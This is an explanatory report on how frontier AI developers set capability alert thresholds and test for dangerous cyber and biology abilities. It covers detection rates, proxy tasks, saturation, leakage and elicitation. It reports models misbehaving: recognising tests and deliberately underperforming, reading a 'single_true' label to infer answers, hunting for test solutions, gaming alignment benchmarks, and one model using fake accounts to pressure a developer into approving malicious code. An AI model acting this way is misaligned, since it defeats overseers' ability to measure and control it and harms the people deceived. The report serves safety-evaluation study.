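With a doubling time of 8 months, the one-hour alert is lower than it needs to be. At 4.7 months, it leaves barely enough time to get the safeguards ready. At 2 months, the safeguards could be six months late. To prevent that, the developer would have to set the alert at tasks that take an expert seven and a half minutes, and it would then be triggered by models that almost nobody considers dangerous.

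The formula assumes the worst case, in which a model passes the alert level just after a test and the developer doesn't find out for another six months. If the model passed it just before a test, the developer would have almost six more months of warning. Planning for the worst case is still sensible, because the developer doesn't control when the ability appears.

Testing every three months instead of every six adds three months to each lead time. In the fastest case, however, even continuous testing would leave a lead time of zero, because the six months of preparation take up the whole buffer. The developer would do better to start building safeguards before the alert, which reduces the last term in the formula and, unlike a lower alert threshold, does not require a better test.

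The pace can also change after the developer chooses the buffer. Suppose it expects a doubling time of 8 months and sets the alert at 2 hours 50 minutes, which is just low enough. If the doubling time then falls to 4.7 months, the model goes from alert to threshold in about seven months rather than twelve, and the safeguards are five months late. A related risk is that dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, which is why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins in thresholds.

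The formula leaves out the time testing takes. Under its older policy, Anthropic aimed to finish an assessment and decide what to do within about a month, which is almost half of the 2.1 months left in the middle row. Experiments with people take longer. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its biology studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies were complete. Even reliable results from such studies can therefore be a poor warning about the current model.

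METR's template handles the gap between tests differently. Before training a larger version of a leading model, a developer must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next increase in scale will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside party must approve it. Without an approved case, the developer cannot go ahead, even if no test has raised an alarm. But the argument depends on a forecast, and Anthropic's trouble with the sixfold buffer suggests that such forecasts are hard to make.

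### When tests can miss

The formula also assumes that a test always detects a model that has passed the alert level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, drop this assumption and treat detection as a matter of chance. Their mathematics rests on four simplifications:

- All dangers lie on a single scale, and each test measures one level on it.
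- At each level *y*, the tests have a sensitivity *r(y)*, the rate at which they detect that an AI system has reached that level. The rate is high where there are many good tests and zero where there are none.
- A system always fails tests for levels above its true level, so there are no false alarms.
- The testers' estimate of the danger is the highest level at which the system passes a test.

For the estimate to be no higher than some level *x*, every test between *x* and the system's true level must have missed. The probability of this is:

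P(estimate ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ *r(u)* d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to the true level

If the sensitivity is the same everywhere, the integral is just *r* times the distance between the two levels. The formula then gives two useful results. One is the bias, which is the average estimate minus the true level. Once the system is well above the bottom of the scale, the bias settles at about −1/*r*, so doubling the sensitivity halves the average error. (Bova and colleagues describe the bias as positive, but by their own definition it is negative: the estimate is too low.)

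The other result is that the chance testers have noticed a system crossing a given level is 1 − exp(−*rd*), where *d* is how far the system is now beyond that level. In the table below, *d* is in doublings of the time horizon, and the sensitivities are invented.

| Doublings past the level | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% | 98% |
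| 3 | 78% | 95% | over 99% |

The first row is zero for every sensitivity because a system cannot pass a test of an ability it doesn't have. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the danger. Tests aimed at the dangerous level can only give a late alarm, however good they are. Tests can warn early only if the developer reacts to a level low enough that a system can overshoot it without becoming dangerous.

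In the earlier example, the alert is set three doublings below the threshold. If the sensitivity is 1, there is a 95% chance that the alert has sounded by the time the system reaches the threshold. But the developer needs the alert six months earlier, and if it tests every six months, the last test that leaves enough time could come as early as twelve months before the system reaches the threshold. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the system would then be less than half a doubling past the alert level, and the chance of detection would be only 36%. With a doubling time of 8 months, it would be 78%. The developer can therefore rely on the 2.1-month margin in the first table only if its tests are close to perfect.

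At least in the basic version of the mathematics, repeating the same tests more often would not fix this, because a system that misses a test at one level keeps missing it. Only tests at newly reached levels add information. The developer would need more tests, or better ones, just above the alert level.

Bova and colleagues also show where a set of tests is most likely to fail. In their simulations, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. When the less sensitive set covers the whole scale evenly, the chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the threshold is just under 10%. If sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies above the drop, the chance exceeds 80% even for the more sensitive set.

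This is a plausible picture of real testing, because it is easiest to write tests for abilities that models already have or nearly have. But putting all the effort into tests beyond the threshold is not a good answer either, because testers would see little sign of progress until the system was already dangerous, and people might find that reassuring. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between harder tests and tests near the current frontier.

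The calculated probabilities deserve little weight. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that sensitivity is difficult to infer from any real evaluation. The assumption that the tests are independent is especially doubtful. If testers prompt a model badly, it may fail every test for the same reason, and ten more tests would help much less than the formula implies. The real chance of a miss would then generally be higher than the calculated one.

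### False alarms and missed alarms

Setting an alert lower makes missed alarms less likely but false alarms more likely, and false alarms also do harm. When Google DeepMind introduced its framework, Dragan and colleagues acknowledged that safeguards may slow innovation and make models less widely accessible. Frequent false alarms also make real ones easier to dismiss. Bova and colleagues list such dismissal among the barriers to effective testing, since people under a tight deadline may treat a real warning as a false positive and then put their effort into justifying that choice.

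The standard way to balance false alarms against missed ones is to compare the losses they cause. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss *F*, a missed alarm causes a loss *M*, and responding to a real warning prevents the harm. A developer should then raise the alarm whenever the probability of danger is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, this threshold is 1 in 21, or about 5%. About 95% of alarms raised at exactly that probability would be false, and the policy would still be correct. So a record with many false alarms does not by itself show that a company set its alert threshold too low.

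Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment, which a developer can use in order of increasing effort. The developer first uses quick benchmarks to compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, testers check whether it has a specific ability that would remove an obstacle to serious harm. If they find no remaining obstacle, they simulate a large part of the attack, for instance by having novices attempt a harmless version with and without the model. A false alarm at the first stage then leads to some extra testing rather than a delayed release, so the developer can set that alert very low.

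The later stages of this approach are slow, which is a weakness because a quick early test is useful only if a better one can follow it in time. Anthropic ran into this problem in biology. By February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, and the slower studies remained ambiguous. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

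A low alert threshold makes such a zone more likely because the first warning comes further ahead of the real danger. The developer can still respond well by putting the safeguards in place and keeping them there, as Anthropic did, but other people find uncertain evidence less persuasive. Anthropic found that its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

### A ladder of precursor abilities

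A single alert threshold shows that a model has entered the buffer, but not how far it has got. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a paper from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, proposes a series of warnings. It suggests breaking each dangerous ability down into smaller abilities that a model must have first, called "but for" skills because the dangerous action would be impossible without them. Researchers would arrange these skills in zones, from basic abilities up to the dangerous ability itself, and track which zone each model had reached.

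In an invented example from cybersecurity, the first rung of the ladder might be recognising a known type of flaw in code. The next rungs might be writing a working attack on a known flaw, finding an unknown flaw in poorly defended software, and breaking into a hardened system without help. Each rung could trigger its own response, so a developer might start improving security at the second rung and restrict access at the third, rather than doing everything at once after a single alarm.

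Apollo Research also proposes that developers report a precursor ability as soon as they identify it, before releasing the model. The reports would go to government bodies such as AI safety institutes, which could then warn one another. This would give lead time to people outside the company, who may need it more. If developers agreed on the same sequence of precursor abilities, governments could also compare warnings from different developers.

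Anthropic's older policy already contained one checkpoint of this kind. The company considered its two thresholds for automating AI research ruled out if it could show that a model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place, publish an update on its progress, and begin testing for the thresholds themselves. This was useful because testers could measure the simpler ability long before they had a good test for automated research.

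The main objection to ladders is that abilities may not arrive in the expected order. If a model becomes dangerous without first reaching a rung, the researchers were wrong to call that rung necessary. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to base ladders on how humans learn. A human attacker may have to understand a program before finding a flaw in it, whereas a model might find the flaw by trying an enormous number of inputs. The model would then become dangerous without passing the lower test, so the test would not trigger an alert.

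Even if the rungs are in the right order, the spacing between them may be wrong. A model could climb three rungs in one training run, so the number of rungs left doesn't show how much time is left. Barnett and Thiergart raised this problem when they warned that the ability meant to serve as a warning and the dangerous one might arrive together. Bova and colleagues face the same difficulty, since their single scale of danger assumes that abilities come in a known order.

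Researchers could partly check a ladder by looking at older models. If several generations of models from different developers gained the abilities in the predicted order, researchers could place some trust in the ladder, though a new training method could still break the pattern. If a model passed a high rung while failing a lower one, developers should stop relying on the lower one as a warning and test for the dangerous ability directly. Several independent branches would also be safer than a single sequence, because a model that bypassed one warning might still set off another.

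## Whether test tasks stand for the real danger

Every alert threshold is a score on a task that approximates the dangerous activity. Some of these proxy tasks are quick enough to run on every new model but only loosely resemble a real attack. Others are much more realistic but take a team of specialists months. The table lists the main kinds from least to most realistic.

| Proxy task | What it measures | What it leaves out |
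|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity** | | |
| Set puzzles | Standard techniques on small programs with a planted flaw | The size and mess of real software, where there may be no flaw to find |
| Exploit tasks | Turning a known flaw in real software into a working attack | Finding the flaw, and getting from one program into a whole network |
| Cyber ranges | Linking many steps to take over a simulated network | Often, any defenders who would notice and respond |
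| Real software | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used products | The organisation that runs the product, with its staff and other defences |
| **Biology** | | |
| Question sets | Knowledge, including some that laboratories rarely publish | Whether anybody could put the knowledge to use |
| Protocol troubleshooting | Working out from a description why an experiment failed | Noticing the failure at the bench and carrying out the repair |
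| Planning exercises | How much better people's written plans are with the model's help | Carrying out the plan |
| Supervised laboratory trials | Whether novices with a model complete more real laboratory work | Dangerous agents, and the need to get materials and a laboratory in secret |

Lee and Brumley (2026) built ExploitBench because earlier tests counted crashing a program as success. A crash shows that a model can reach a flaw, but an attacker usually wants to control the program. ExploitBench therefore has 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker likes. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets the source code, a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it.

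Even a test on real software can be an imperfect proxy for a real attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts supervised Astra's attack on a browser but could not give it ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version.

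In biology, the closest proxies for the real danger are slow but not especially expensive. METR (2026) describes a trial by the research group Active Site in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks. The trial cost $1.9 million. METR puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of troubleshooting questions, at about $0.4 million, and that of another question set, LAB-Bench, at $2.9 million. Testers can rerun a question set on each new model, but four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way.

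### Saturation

On 18 May 2026, the best mean score on ExploitBench was 9.90 steps out of 16, according to the blog post *ExploitBench* (2026). By 1 September, Astra had a perfect score. The test's designers had divided it into steps so that it would show gradual progress, but within four months it could no longer measure improvement. OpenAI had by then retired two older tests, including its set puzzles, for the same reason.

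People sometimes call a test saturated when models have only overtaken human experts on it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, points out that Anthropic called VCT saturated when the best score by any model was 43.8%. Astra scored about 56% in September 2026, so the test can still distinguish better models from worse ones. But it is no longer useful as an alarm, because OpenAI sets its alert level at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and every model as good as Astra will exceed that.

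*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by SecureBio, the non-profit that developed VCT, argues that tests usually last for a few generations of models. If testers introduce each new test before the old one saturates, they can keep an unbroken record of progress. This works well for comparing models, but testers still need to know where on the new scale the danger begins.

### Leakage

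A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. The flaws in ExploitBench were public and already patched, as Epoch AI notes, so descriptions of them could easily have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw and used it to take control.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives these scores for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model in cybersecurity:

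| | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. On the original test, a model gets credit for everything it achieves across five attempts at a flaw, and Sol's score includes partial progress. The newer score counts only attacks that end with the model running its own code. The newer test also includes official releases of Chrome, and some of the flaws it covers may not allow such an attack, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Sol's 5.5% is also too low because the number of turns was limited. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%.

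The lower score is arguably more alarming, because Astra found two previously unknown flaws while working on the new version and used them in its attacks. That is much closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold than a perfect score on old flaws.

Testers have two main ways to prevent leakage. They can use recent events, as Anthropic did when it tested models on financial programs that attackers had exploited only after the models' knowledge cutoff. They can also keep the material private, as with SRE-Bench, which uses tasks from 19 privately developed programs to test whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. But Astra solved 99.2% of those tasks within four attempts, so even a leak-free test can be nearly saturated when a company first reports it. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

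Answers can leak during the test itself. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from groups of five. It was not supposed to know that each group contained exactly one, but some early versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". In the Hugging Face break-in, a far more serious case, OpenAI's models were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

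### Missing obstacles

A proxy task may test a model against the wrong obstacle. For example, a cyber range where nobody is watching would overstate the danger from a model that triggers hundreds of security alerts, because the model can score very well there and still be caught within minutes on a guarded network.

The same test score implies different risks depending on who is using the model, because attackers face different obstacles. A trained biologist with a laboratory may need only advice on a failed experiment, while a novice without a laboratory would still be stuck with that advice in hand.

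Proxies can also include an obstacle that attackers don't face. In ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, the model has to explain how to fix errors deliberately added to published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. A low score is therefore not very reassuring.

Astra's results show how much the choice of test can matter. On OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, it scored 45%, below the expert level of 54%, even when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. On a similar test based on unpublished procedures, which might be expected to be harder for a model, it scored 63% by the same method, above the expert level of 36%. The two groups of experts were different and both were small, but the results also suggest that neither test cleanly measures a single "troubleshooting" ability.

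### The dispute over biology question sets

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies in June 2025, soon after Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered VCT by far the most informative set because it covers practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. They thought many questions in WMDP, another common set, were more like a science quiz.

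Ho and Berg found many of the other tests too poorly described to judge. In one Anthropic trial, for example, people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its danger level at five times that baseline, or 125%, and had not explained whether such a score was possible. Overall, Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

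Sceptics' deeper objection is that written tests miss tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for the know-how that scientists pick up through practice and can't easily put into words. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the example of recognising, from subtle visual cues, when a reaction has reached the right point. If novices can learn this only at the bench, a model could answer every question correctly and still not get them through the experiment. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise accounts of how AI would increase the risk of physical harm, and for tests under realistic conditions.

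In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier. They argue that it can be divided into smaller abilities, many of which a model can explain in words. Their main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives through complex chemical processes. He had no formal scientific training, relied heavily on online sources and repeatedly solved unexpected problems, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

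This is a good reason not to assume that the barrier will hold, but it does not show that the barrier is gone. We can tell little from one success about how many people would fail, and his work was in chemistry rather than virology. Even with accurate instructions, a novice may misread them or fail to notice that something has gone wrong in the experiment.

However, the Norwegian had no AI. If determined amateurs can learn these skills from the internet, the danger is greater than sceptics believe, but a model may also add less to it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for novices concern what the model adds. A small pilot by Anthropic is consistent with the model adding little. All eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with no sign that those using Claude did better. Active Site's much larger trial also found that AI had no significant effect on whether participants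 completed all the core tasks.

Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. Lack of laboratory access is another obstacle that written tests mostly miss, but many people already have access. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) adds that automation and outsourcing may make equipment less of an obstacle in future, and that some kinds of knowledge help people work around a lack of equipment. For reasons like these, Ho and Berg considered Anthropic's extra protections largely justified, even though they found the evidence of danger weak.

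So the question sets measure something an attacker would need, not the risk of an attack. The organisations behind such tests increasingly acknowledge this. SecureBio accepts that the link between test scores and potential harm is "poorly understood". The security non-profit NTI and Concordia AI convened a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the UK and the US. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which describes the group, states that capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies all fail to measure biological risk directly.

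### Ruling danger out and showing it

An imperfect proxy can still be useful if testers know which results to trust. An easy proxy is best for ruling danger out. If a model cannot do a simple step that every route to the harm requires, it cannot complete any of those routes. But passing is weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models can do the simple step too.

When a proxy is harder than the real task, success is stronger evidence than failure. Breaking into a fully protected browser leaves little doubt that a model can attack browsers. A model that fails may have been stopped by an obstacle that a real attacker could have avoided.

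A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose testers initially give a model a 20% chance of being dangerous. The easy test is passed by 98% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones. The hard test is passed by only 40% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones.

| | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance of danger if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 1% | 29% |
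| Hard test | 13% | 91% |

A model that fails the easy test is very unlikely to be dangerous, but a pass barely changes the estimate. The 1% figure assumes that dangerous models almost always pass. Testers can't assume this if the harm doesn't really require the task, as with ProtocolQA, or if they fail to draw out the model's full ability.

This explains Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Models now do better than experts on most question sets, as METR notes, so the results are mostly uninformative passes. OpenAI has responded by introducing harder tests for its Critical level, though these are still easier than the real task. In one, the model sees the effects of about half of a set of small changes to a human protein and has to predict the effects of the rest. OpenAI reasons that designing something new would be less constrained than this, so a low score may indicate that the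 model is not close to Critical. Astra scored 0.40, below the alert level of 0.60, but OpenAI calls that level preliminary and based it partly on a survey of 14 experts.

Hard tests are much more practical in cybersecurity than in biology, where the hardest test would be to make the weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists secrecy requirements and bans on testing among the reasons AI's real-world effect on such weapons remains unclear. A company can therefore show that a model has reached a dangerous level in cybersecurity, but in biology it will more often have to act because it can no longer rule out the danger.

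SecureBio proposes using laboratory trials to make the cheaper tests more informative. Researchers would record where a model's advice helped or misled people in a trial, then check whether question sets reveal the same strengths and weaknesses. If they do, testers could use the question sets to estimate how much a newer model would help, without running another trial each time. But researchers would need several large trials with different models to establish how question-set results relate to trial results, and SecureBio considers only Active Site's trial large enough so far.

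## Whether a low score means a low capability

A model can get a misleadingly low score even on a task that is a good proxy for the danger, because the score also depends on the testers. The third premise, that scores reflect what a model can do, is therefore much more reliable for high scores than for low ones.

If a model breaks into a test network without having seen the solution, it clearly has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor tools, run out of computing budget, misread the instructions, refused to help or been unlucky. Barnett and Thiergart therefore say that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. They know of no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. A model can also learn during a task, so one that knows most steps of an attack might work out the rest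 as it goes.

Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on similar questions, but it may do worse against the targets real attackers choose, which can differ from those in the set.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failure cannot guarantee that the ability is absent. It can still be good evidence, depending on how skilled the testers are. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let *e* be the probability that the testers would draw the ability out if it were there. If a model without the ability never passes, then after a failure:

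chance that the model has the ability = *p*(1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *pe*)

The table shows the result for a model that initially has a 30% chance of having the ability.

| Chance that testers would draw out the ability (*e*) | Chance that the model has it, after a failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

So a failed test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, or no evidence at all, depending on *e*. Testers don't know *e*, but some of the best evidence about it comes from cases where someone retested a model that had done badly and got better results.

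### How scores rise without a new model

One of the largest recorded improvements in a test score came from better agent software, the program that lets a model run commands, look at the results and try again. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write more data into a part of its memory than fits there. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better agent software. According to Barnett and Thiergart, it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. If a developer had set an alert at 50%, the first score would have been well below it, and the new software would have triggered it without any change to the model.

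Repeated attempts matter most when success is rare. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, testers who run it ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who runs it 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of a program can tolerate that many failures, but one inside a guarded network probably can't, because the failures may alert the defenders.

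The computing budget can have a similar effect. Testers often measure it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its narrow cyber tasks, self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that results under this cap understate what the models can do. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six tasks that AISI expected to take an expert more than eight hours. It completed the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap.

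On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and found performance would probably still improve with more. Recent models gain the most from a larger budget. A fixed cap therefore hides more of a new model's ability than an old one's, which is a serious drawback in an early-warning test.

The token cap still makes sense for comparing models over time. Without it, models succeed so often on the narrow tasks that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. But a test meant to rule out danger needs the most generous set-up possible. AISI avoids confusion by stating its conditions along with its results. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in its test. Shortening this to "Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do 16-minute tasks" omits the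 token limit, the success rate and the kind of task.

Further training can also raise a score. A developer can train a model on the dangerous task itself to see how good it becomes, but this requires examples of success. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the approach therefore doesn't work for abilities beyond those of humans. A developer has no examples, for instance, of a type of software flaw that nobody has discovered.

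Finally, testers may have an unfinished version of the model. After AISI had reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a version saved during training). This checkpoint completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Someone who had read only the first report might have thought the second attack was too hard for Mythos Preview. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the best models can do. This is a particular problem for tests before release, because the developer may still be improving the model while outsiders test it.

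### Success with help as an early warning

Agent software and larger budgets mostly reveal ability that a model already has. Incalmo, an attack toolkit from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, also does part of the work. The model selects the next step, such as attacking a particular server, and specialised programs carry it out.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its models could not successfully attack realistic networks of about 50 machines on their own. But when given Incalmo, a software toolkit, Claude and other companies' models replicated an attack similar to a large theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

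*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. An attack succeeded if it captured at least one critical asset, such as a sensitive database. With Claude Sonnet 4 making the decisions, the Incalmo system succeeded in 37 networks. The best earlier system, which gave the same model a prompt written with an expert and let it type commands, succeeded in 3. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use.

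The earlier systems failed partly because the models got commands wrong, pursued irrelevant tasks and accumulated too much information as the attack went on. With the expert's prompt, models carried out only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks correctly. Incalmo dealt with these weaknesses, and the models could then plan well enough to complete most of the attacks.

Success with help could therefore serve as an early warning, because a model that needs help with only one or two things may soon manage without it. A developer could set its alert threshold at success with the toolkit and its capability threshold at success without it. Anthropic said its test set-up would let it warn when models got better at working alone, but an alert based on assisted success would have come sooner.

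Consistent with this idea, Mythos Preview completed AISI's ranges on its own about a year after Anthropic's report. Anthropic had also predicted that better models might make some of Incalmo's help unnecessary.

But one case can't establish how much lead time such a warning usually gives. AISI's ranges may also be easier than some of the networks in the Incalmo experiments, because they are small and undefended and the model starts with access to the network. We would also need to know how often models succeed with help but don't later succeed alone, and nobody is likely to keep a record of that.

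A bigger weakness is that the warning hardly distinguishes between models. Singer and colleagues found that the choice of model was not critical, and that smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 could succeed in most of the networks. Many models would have triggered the warning at once, as soon as somebody built the toolkit. If the researchers had finished that toolkit, Incalmo, six months later, the apparent lead time would have been six months shorter, even though the models were the same.

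The toolkit was partly responsible for the attacks' success, but automation without a language model was not enough in the same study. Caldera, an established attack tool with a library of more than 1,000 actions, was largely unable to complete the attacks in a sample of ten networks. Running Incalmo's own programs on a simple fixed plan would be a better comparison, because it would show how much the model's decisions add.

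For thresholds about misuse, a model's success with a toolkit may come too late to be an early warning, because attackers can use toolkits too. Singer and colleagues published theirs, Incalmo, for defenders and researchers to build on. In 2025, a person with Incalmo and a suitable model could already attack networks like the ones tested, at least where the flaws were publicly known. Assisted success is more useful as a warning about what models will do alone. OpenAI's Critical level is partly about models acting alone, but it also involves unknown flaws or new strategies, which these experiments did not test.

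Testers could get a better signal by varying the amount of help. For instance, they could remove Incalmo's programs one at a time and record how many each new model still needs. This would show progress even while every model scored zero without help, and it would distinguish between models that all succeed with the full toolkit. It would also make failures more informative, because a model that fails even with generous help is probably further from the dangerous capability than one that fails without help.

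### Whether testers can outdo attackers

To judge the risk of misuse, testers need to get at least as much out of a model as any attacker will, but they don't need to discover everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, because testers can have better access than attackers. A developer's own testers can use a version without safety training and train it further on dangerous tasks. If they still cannot get the model to do something dangerous, an attacker with only the public version will probably fail as well, which is a good reason not to dismiss all negative results.

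Outside testers often don't have this advantage. Singer and colleagues could not test GPT-5 because OpenAI's safeguards stopped the model from carrying out attacks. METR (2026) had much better access in September 2026, when it assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also let METR use the model and see its reasoning for 10 working days. An attacker would have less information but more time, and could use tools that did not exist when METR did its tests.

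Testers also lose their advantage in access if attackers steal a model's weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then retrain the model too. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of leading models, and doubted that testers could match a state's resources and specialists. A state might not bother to get the most out of a model that is worse than its own hackers, but it would have more reason to if the model were better than them or could do their work on a much larger scale.

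Testers are probably less likely than in 2024 to miss an ability because their software is clumsy. Barnett and Thiergart thought that future models might need less specialised software to show their abilities, and AISI now gets near-perfect results on its longest narrow tasks with simple agent software. But newer models also benefit more from large budgets, so the risk of missing an ability by ending a test too soon may have grown.

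Better access is much less reassuring about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because nobody has to draw out such a model's abilities and it may use some that the testers never found.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than it can. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call AI abilities and behaviours that undermine human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Their research priorities include developing tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

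Some of the recent evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI test to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. But they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of the test. If it came from awareness of the test, the newer models might be just as aggressive as Mythos 5 when nobody is testing them.

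Cotra (2026) raises a similar doubt about alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game these benchmarks.

A model that recognises a test may hold back, but recognising the test doesn't give it abilities it lacks. Success is therefore still strong evidence of an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. More tests may not help much, because a model that holds back on one may hold back on all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with a dangerous ability would hide it successfully in every test. Then *e* in the formula above can't exceed 90%, however skilled the testers are. If the initial chance of danger was 30%, no number of failed tests could reduce it below about 4%.

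### When safety depends on what a model cannot do

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relies partly on negative results to assess, as of August 2026, whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be underestimating both these capabilities and how often its models are aware of tests.

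Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

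If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that doesn't show that a more capable model is safe. The developer has to show that the new model is also incapable of great harm, or that its safeguards or alignment training are good enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had already relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier. Anthropic has released much more capable models since then, so the same argument now has less room for error.

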